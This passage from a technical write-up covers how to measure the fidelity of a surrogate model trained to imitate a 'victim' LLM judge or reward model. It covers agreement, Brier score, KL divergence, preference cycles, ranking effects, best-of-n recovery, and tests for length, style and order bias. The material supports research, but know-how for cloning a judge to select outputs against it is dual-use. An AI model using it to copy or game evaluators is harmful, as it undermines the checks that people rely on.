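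where $M$ is the number of training comparisons and $K$ is the amount of selection, equal to $d^2$ in best-of-$n$ sampling. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, stronger selection brings no further gain and may do harm. Collecting more verdicts raises this limit only slowly. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the largest possible gain by about 41%.

### Testing on pairs from the intended use

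The most direct way to measure how a surrogate will perform in use is to sample pairs from that use and query the victim on them. The sample should have the same kinds of prompts, response models and judging instructions as the surrogate's actual work. If the surrogate will choose among 16 candidates, the sample should include pairs of the candidates it scores highest. Collecting new verdicts also avoids relying on stored ones from an earlier version of the victim, and querying the victim twice on some pairs measures its self-agreement on this distribution.

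Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, apply a similar check to scores. They adjust a cheap judge's scores to predict GPT-5's labels, using responses from one source. For each new source, they collect a small sample of GPT-5 labels and test whether the average prediction error is zero. In their experiment, the adjusted scores remained accurate on average for three new sources but not for a deliberately unhelpful one, where GPT-5's labels averaged 0.31 below the predictions. When a source fails the test, they either readjust the scores with new labels or decline to report an absolute value for that source.

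To measure preference agreement, the researcher needs to count the pairs on which the surrogate and the victim judge give the same verdict, rather than compare averages, because opposite errors can cancel in an average. With 200 independent pairs from each source, the margin of error at 80% agreement is about 5.5 points, which is small enough to detect a large drop in agreement.

The researcher can get a more precise estimate from the same number of verdicts by sampling more heavily where mismatches are likely. Suppose the surrogate is confident on 60% of the pairs from actual use and matches the victim on 98% of them, but is uncertain on the other 40% and matches the victim on only 60% of those. A simple random sample of 400 pairs gives a margin of error of 3.7 points. Sampling 120 confident pairs and 280 uncertain ones, then weighting the two agreement rates by 0.6 and 0.4, reduces the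 margin to 2.7 points. Without the weights, the agreement estimate from the same sample would be about 71% instead of 82.8%.

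## What a pairwise verdict leaves out

A pairwise verdict records which response the victim prefers, but not by how much. A victim that scores two responses 9 and 8 gives the same verdict as one that scores them 9 and 2. The more likely verdict is also the same whether the victim picks the first response 55% or 95% of the time. A surrogate can therefore match the victim's verdicts and still be a poor substitute when someone needs scores, rankings or a choice among many responses.

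### Comparing scores and probabilities

If both models give pointwise scores, the simplest comparison is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the surrogate's score $\hat{y}_i$ and the victim's score $y_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|.$$

A surrogate that scores every response two points lower than the victim does still matches every verdict. One that gives 7 and 8 where the victim gives 8 and 7 is off by one point per response, but it reverses the verdict. Comparing the models on the first response's score minus the second's removes the constant offset. By that measure, the first surrogate has no error and the second is off by two points.

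Sun and colleagues' results show that how often a surrogate matches the victim's verdicts can be a poor guide to how close its scores are. Their fully fine-tuned 0.6B surrogate matched more of GPT-5.4's verdicts on Alpaca than the 1.7B one did, but its scores were off by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 1.82 for the larger model. With the reward model UniRRM as the victim, two Llama surrogates trained by different methods had nearly the same score error, 0.86 and 0.88 on a five-point scale, but matched 76.6% and 61.8% of its verdicts, respectively.

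Probabilities need a different comparison. Let $v$ be 1 if the victim picks the first response and 0 if it picks the second, and let $r$ be the surrogate's probability of picking the first. The Brier score is the average of $(v-r)^2$, and lower is better. If the victim picks the first response with probability $p$, the expected value on that pair is

$$(p-r)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term depends only on the victim, so it is the same for every surrogate tested on those pairs. One stored verdict per pair is therefore enough to estimate which of two surrogates has probabilities closer to the victim's. In the earlier example of an inconsistent victim, the exact copy had a lower agreement rate than a surrogate that always gave the more likely verdict, but the exact copy has the better Brier score, 0.063 compared with 0.090.

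Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two probabilities directly:

$$D(p \,\|\, r) = p \log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}.$$

If the victim's probability is 0.95, a surrogate at 0.90 has a divergence of 0.017 (with natural logarithms) and one at 0.55 has a divergence of 0.41, although all three favour the same response. The divergence is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to a verdict that the victim sometimes returns. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gave to the victim's verdict. It equals this divergence plus a term that depends only on the victim. Like the Brier score, it can rank surrogates from stored verdicts.

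| Comparison | What the researcher needs from the victim |
|---|---|
| Score error | A pointwise score for each response |
| Brier score or log loss | One verdict per pair |
| Squared difference in probabilities | Two or more independent verdicts per pair, or token probabilities |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Token probabilities, or enough repeated verdicts to estimate $p$ closely |

An LLM samples each piece of text using token probabilities, which only some services return. When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the probability of its final digit reflects only that one line of reasoning.

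A researcher can also ask the victim to state a probability. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that GPT-5's stated probabilities were better calibrated than its token probabilities, with average errors of 0.12 and 0.27 respectively. But calibration measures how well a probability predicts that the verdict is right. Measuring fidelity requires the probability that the victim would repeat its verdict, which can be quite different.

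### Surrogates trained on one kind of output

Sun and colleagues trained each surrogate on 600 GPT-5.4 outputs of a single kind, then tested it on scores, pairwise verdicts and rankings of three responses. The table gives the results on Alpaca. The last row shows their main method, which collects only scores from the victim and converts them into verdicts and rankings for training.

| Training data | Exact score matches | Mean score error | Preference agreement | Exact ranking matches |
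|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 32.5% | 1.88 | 17.1% | 23.5% |
| Pairwise verdicts only | 2.5% | 3.14 | 83.2% | 37.4% |
| Rankings only | 12.3% | 2.63 | 63.7% | 69.6% |
| Scores, converted into all three | 38.3% | 1.78 | 77.1% | 63.4% |

The surrogate trained on verdicts alone had the highest preference agreement but predicted the victim's scores worst. It matched only 2.5% of them, while random guessing on a ten-point scale would match 10%. It may have learned to end every reply with 1, 2 or 3, the codes for the three verdicts, and kept giving low numbers when the prompt asked for a score. On GPT4All it matched 14.6% of scores, but its average error was even larger, at 3.27 points.

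Despite these failures, the surrogates may still have learned something about the other kinds of judgment. The score-trained surrogate's 17.1% agreement may largely reflect malformed verdicts, and comparing its scores for the two responses would have been a better test of whether it had learned GPT-5.4's preferences. The verdict-trained surrogate ranked only 37.4% of triples correctly when asked for a ranking, but at 83.2% agreement, its pairwise verdicts would give the correct order for about 58% of triples if its errors were independent.

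The victims' own outputs aren't fully consistent either. Their direct verdicts matched their rankings 95.0% of the time on average, but matched the verdicts derived from their scores only 88.7% of the time.

A direct verdict can also contain information that the scores lack. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Its scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, while its direct verdicts tied on 3.9%. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response, the direct verdicts matched those labels 78.5% of the time. Scores and direct verdicts can't replace each other, so a fidelity test should use whichever one people will use the surrogate to produce.

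### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose the victim prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. These preferences are intransitive, meaning that no ranking from best to worst is consistent with all three. A surrogate that scores each response alone would need

$$R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A),$$

which is impossible, so it can match at most two of the three verdicts. If a share $c$ of triples are cycles like this and the test includes all three pairs from each triple, the surrogate's agreement cannot exceed $1 - c/3$. A surrogate that reads both responses in one prompt has no such limit.

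Ties create other intransitive patterns. A victim may judge $A$ and $B$ equal and $B$ and $C$ equal, but prefer $A$ to $C$. A scoring surrogate can reproduce this pattern if the researcher counts small score differences as ties. With scores of 7.2, 6.6 and 6.0 and a threshold of 1, only the difference between $A$ and $C$ exceeds the threshold. If the victim instead prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ but judges $A$ and $C$ equal, no threshold can reproduce the pattern, because the surrogate's score difference between $A$ and $C$ would have to be the largest of the three.

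Published rates of intransitivity vary widely, partly because studies count different things. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) takes one response from each of three models and counts the instructions on which the judge's preferences are intransitive. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts sets of ten responses that contain any cycle. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) gives an overall rate and the share of documents with at least one violation. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) gives only an overall rate for GPT-4o's labels.

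| Source | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions, three responses each | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Instructions, three responses each | 20.9–22.9% |
| *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* | GPT-4o | Overall rate | 2.0% |
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | Four judges | Overall rate | 0.8–4.1% |
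| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | Four judges | Documents with at least one violation | 33–67% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Sets of ten responses with any cycle | 38% (mathematics), 64% (coding) |

The high rates in the last two rows can arise even when few triples are cyclic. Ten responses form 120 triples, so if triples were independent, a cycle in 0.85% of them would put at least one cycle in 64% of the sets. Triples are not independent, because one reversed verdict can create several cycles, so the true rate per triple may be higher. Cycles usually reduce a scoring surrogate's best possible agreement only slightly. Even the highest GPT-4-Turbo rate, 8.5%, lowers it by less than three points.

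Some of these cycles are probably noise. A judge that chooses at random on each of three pairs produces a cycle a quarter of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates are not far below that. Xu and colleagues suggest that this judge couldn't tell the responses apart and chose mostly by bias. A researcher can test whether a victim's cycle is stable by repeating all three comparisons and checking whether the majority verdicts still form a cycle.

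Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found no strict cycles, so every intransitive triple included at least one tie. They had six small judges compare school reading passages for ease of comprehension and student essays for quality, asking about each pair in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie. Intransitive triples with two ties and one preference made up 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, and those with two preferences and one tie made up at most 4.9%. A surrogate that scores responses separately could in principle copy most of these preferences if the researcher chose a suitable threshold for ties.

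Preferences can also be inconsistent without any cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each response has a strength $\theta$, and a judge prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B)$. If the victim prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ with probability 0.7 each, the model implies that the victim prefers $A$ to $C$ with probability 0.84. If the actual probability is 0.55, the three verdicts still rank $A$ above $B$ above $C$, but a surrogate that gives each response a single strength can't reproduce all three probabilities. Xu and colleagues measure this inconsistency by comparing each observed probability with the one implied by the other two, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and always finite variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They needed the judge's token probabilities for this.

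### From verdicts to rankings

Most people who run a judge over many pairs want to know which system is better, and the agreement rate alone does not establish whether a surrogate would give the same answer. Suppose the victim compares systems X and Y on 1,000 prompts and prefers X on 520. Two surrogates each disagree with the victim on 150 pairs:

| Surrogate | X wins turned into losses | X losses turned into wins | X's wins | Agreement | Kappa |
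|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced errors | 75 | 75 | 520 | 85% | 0.70 |
| One-sided errors | 150 | 0 | 370 | 85% | 0.70 |

The first surrogate reproduces the victim's result exactly, and the second makes Y the clear winner. Correcting agreement for chance does not distinguish the two. If ties are not allowed and the surrogate's agreement is $A$, its win rate for X can differ from the victim's by up to $1-A$. With 85% agreement, X's wins could be anywhere from 370 to 670. X is guaranteed to keep its majority only if the surrogate agrees with the victim on more than 98% of pairs. The researcher can avoid relying on this worst case by counting the pairs where only the surrogate prefers X separately from those where only the victim does. The difference between these counts is the error in X's win count.

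A similar problem arises when judges assess each system's responses separately. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that a judge only rescales the difference between two versions of a product if it is equally accurate on both, but can reverse the difference if it is not. The same applies when the victim's verdicts are the reference. Suppose the victim passes 75% of the new version's responses and 70% of the old version's. A surrogate that agrees with 80% of the victim's passes and 80% of its failures on each version would pass 65% of the new version's responses and 62% of the old version's, which shrinks the lead from five points to three. If its agreement on the old version were 95% instead, with the new version still at 80%, it would pass 68% of the old version's responses, and the old version would appear better by three points.

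Disagreements also matter more on pairs that are far apart in quality. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in where their errors fell. Judges whose errors fell on pairs far apart in quality produced much worse rankings than those whose errors were evenly spread. This is because, in the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict on a pair with strengths $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ changes the log-likelihood by $|\theta_i - \theta_j|$, so a reversal affects the fit more when the strengths are further apart.

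For the same reason, a judge with unreliable verdicts can produce a reasonable ranking. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the reading pairs, and GPT-5.4-nano did so on 78%, but their rankings correlated about equally with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. Consistency on all pairs had a correlation of 0.56, which was not statistically significant with so few data points.

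*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) provides evidence that model rankings can stay accurate despite a great deal of judge bias. Remeli and Hardt had LLM judges compare answers to benchmark questions without showing them the correct answers. On four of five benchmarks, the resulting rankings correlated above 0.9 with rankings by accuracy. Correcting for style and for a judge's preference for its own model family made little difference, although both answers were right or both were wrong in almost 60% of comparisons. The evidence applies mainly to models that differ noticeably, since the study kept only models at least one percentage point apart in accuracy.

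If judges with different biases all approximately recover the ranking of systems by accuracy, a surrogate can produce the victim's ranking without having learned much about the victim. This surrogate is still useful to someone who needs only a ranking, but ranking agreement is then weaker evidence of fidelity to the victim.

### Choosing the best of several responses

When someone uses a judge to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, a mistake about the top response matters much more than a mistake lower down. Suppose the victim scores four responses 9, 7, 6 and 2. One surrogate reverses only the top two, and another reverses only the bottom two. Each matches the victim on five of the six pairs, but the first picks the response the victim scored 7, while the second picks the one it scored 9.

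Landesberg measures the consequences with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's average} - \text{random average}}{\text{best average} - \text{random average}}.$$

Each term is the average reference score of the chosen responses. Recovery is 0% for random selection and 100% for perfect selection. If the victim's scores are the reference, recovery is 33% for the first surrogate above and 100% for the second.

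In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 chose among four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but recovery was only 21.0%. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, because some prompts had good responses throughout and others had poor ones. Within prompts, the correlation fell to 0.27. Preference agreement avoids this inflation because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Researchers who compare scores need to calculate the correlation within prompts to avoid it.

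Preference agreement can still be misleading. On pairs where GPT-5's scores and the reference both favoured a response, they favoured the same one 67.6% of the time, but recovery was only 21.0%. The difference is largely due to ties. Two-thirds of GPT-5's comparisons within a prompt were ties, which the 67.6% excludes but someone choosing a response has to break at random. Adding deliberately unhelpful responses raised agreement to 88.2% and recovery to 67.2% without changing the judge's ability to separate the good responses.

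Landesberg also tested cheap judges against a stronger one, GPT-5.2. This is closer to comparing a surrogate with a victim, although the cheap judges were existing models, not trained copies. GPT-5-mini had a within-prompt correlation of 0.54 with GPT-5.2 and recovered 52% of the possible gain. GPT-4.1-nano had a correlation of 0.29 and recovered only 2%, so choosing with it was barely better than choosing at random.

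Direct comparisons do not always solve the problem. With two candidates, they raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. With four candidates, comparing every pair did worse than scoring. Recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with scores for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with scores for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The 40-prompt test is small, but both four-candidate results suggest that someone who plans to choose among four responses should test the surrogate on choices among four, using the same procedure.

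### Matching verdicts for different reasons

Two judges can give the same verdicts for different reasons, because the features that might explain a preference often occur together. Suppose a victim always prefers the more accurate response, and the more accurate response is also longer in 850 of 1,000 test pairs. A surrogate that always prefers the longer response will agree with the victim on 85% of pairs.

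Shared mistakes do not prove that two judges work the same way, because judges with very different designs can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with classifier-like models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The two kinds of judge made similar errors, and on criteria with ordered grades they agreed more with each other than with human labels.

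A surrogate's written explanation also doesn't show why it reached its verdict. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with reasoning, GPT-5.4 supplied reasoning only for its scores of single responses. A different model, Qwen3-8B, wrote reasoning to fit the pairwise verdicts derived from those scores. The surrogates agreed closely with GPT-5.4's verdicts, but they had learned their pairwise reasoning from Qwen3-8B.

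Controlled edits test for shared preferences better than agreement on ordinary pairs does. The researcher changes only one feature of a response and has both models judge the original and edited pairs. If padding the second response raises the victim's rate of choosing it from 40% to 52% and the surrogate's from 40% to 41%, the surrogate has not copied the victim's preference for length, however well the two agree on ordinary pairs. The researcher should also have the original pairs judged again, because an inconsistent victim will change some verdicts without any edit.

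To test for length bias, Sun and colleagues add neutral, uninformative text to the start of a response and measure how much the surrogate's expected score rises. They use this test during the surrogate's training but report no comparison with the text's effect on the victim, so their results don't show whether the surrogates reproduce the victims' biases. Padding can make a response worse, so it is harder to tell whether a judge is biased, but this matters less for fidelity because the surrogate's judgments only have to change as the victim's do.

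To test the effect of style, a researcher can add headings, bold text or lists to an answer without changing its wording. Remeli and Hardt estimate this effect without editing the answers. They add the differences in length, headings, bold text and lists between two answers to a Bradley–Terry model and estimate how strongly each affects the judge's choice. A researcher could fit the same model separately to the victim's and the surrogate's verdicts and compare the effects. The estimated effect of style may still include the effect of some unmeasured feature that accompanies it, a problem that a careful edit avoids.

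To test for order bias, the researcher swaps the two responses and compares the effect on the victim's and the surrogate's verdicts. The result may not carry over to another task. Brocai and Becker found that when a swap changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model had favoured the text shown first in 97% of cases on the reading passages but only 3% on the student essays. A surrogate could match this bias on one of these tasks and have the opposite bias on the other.

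Edits can reveal only the differences a researcher thinks to test. Remeli and Hardt found that when both answers were right or both were wrong, repeating text after the final answer made judges more likely to prefer a response. A test limited to headings, bold text and lists would not show whether a surrogate had copied that preference.
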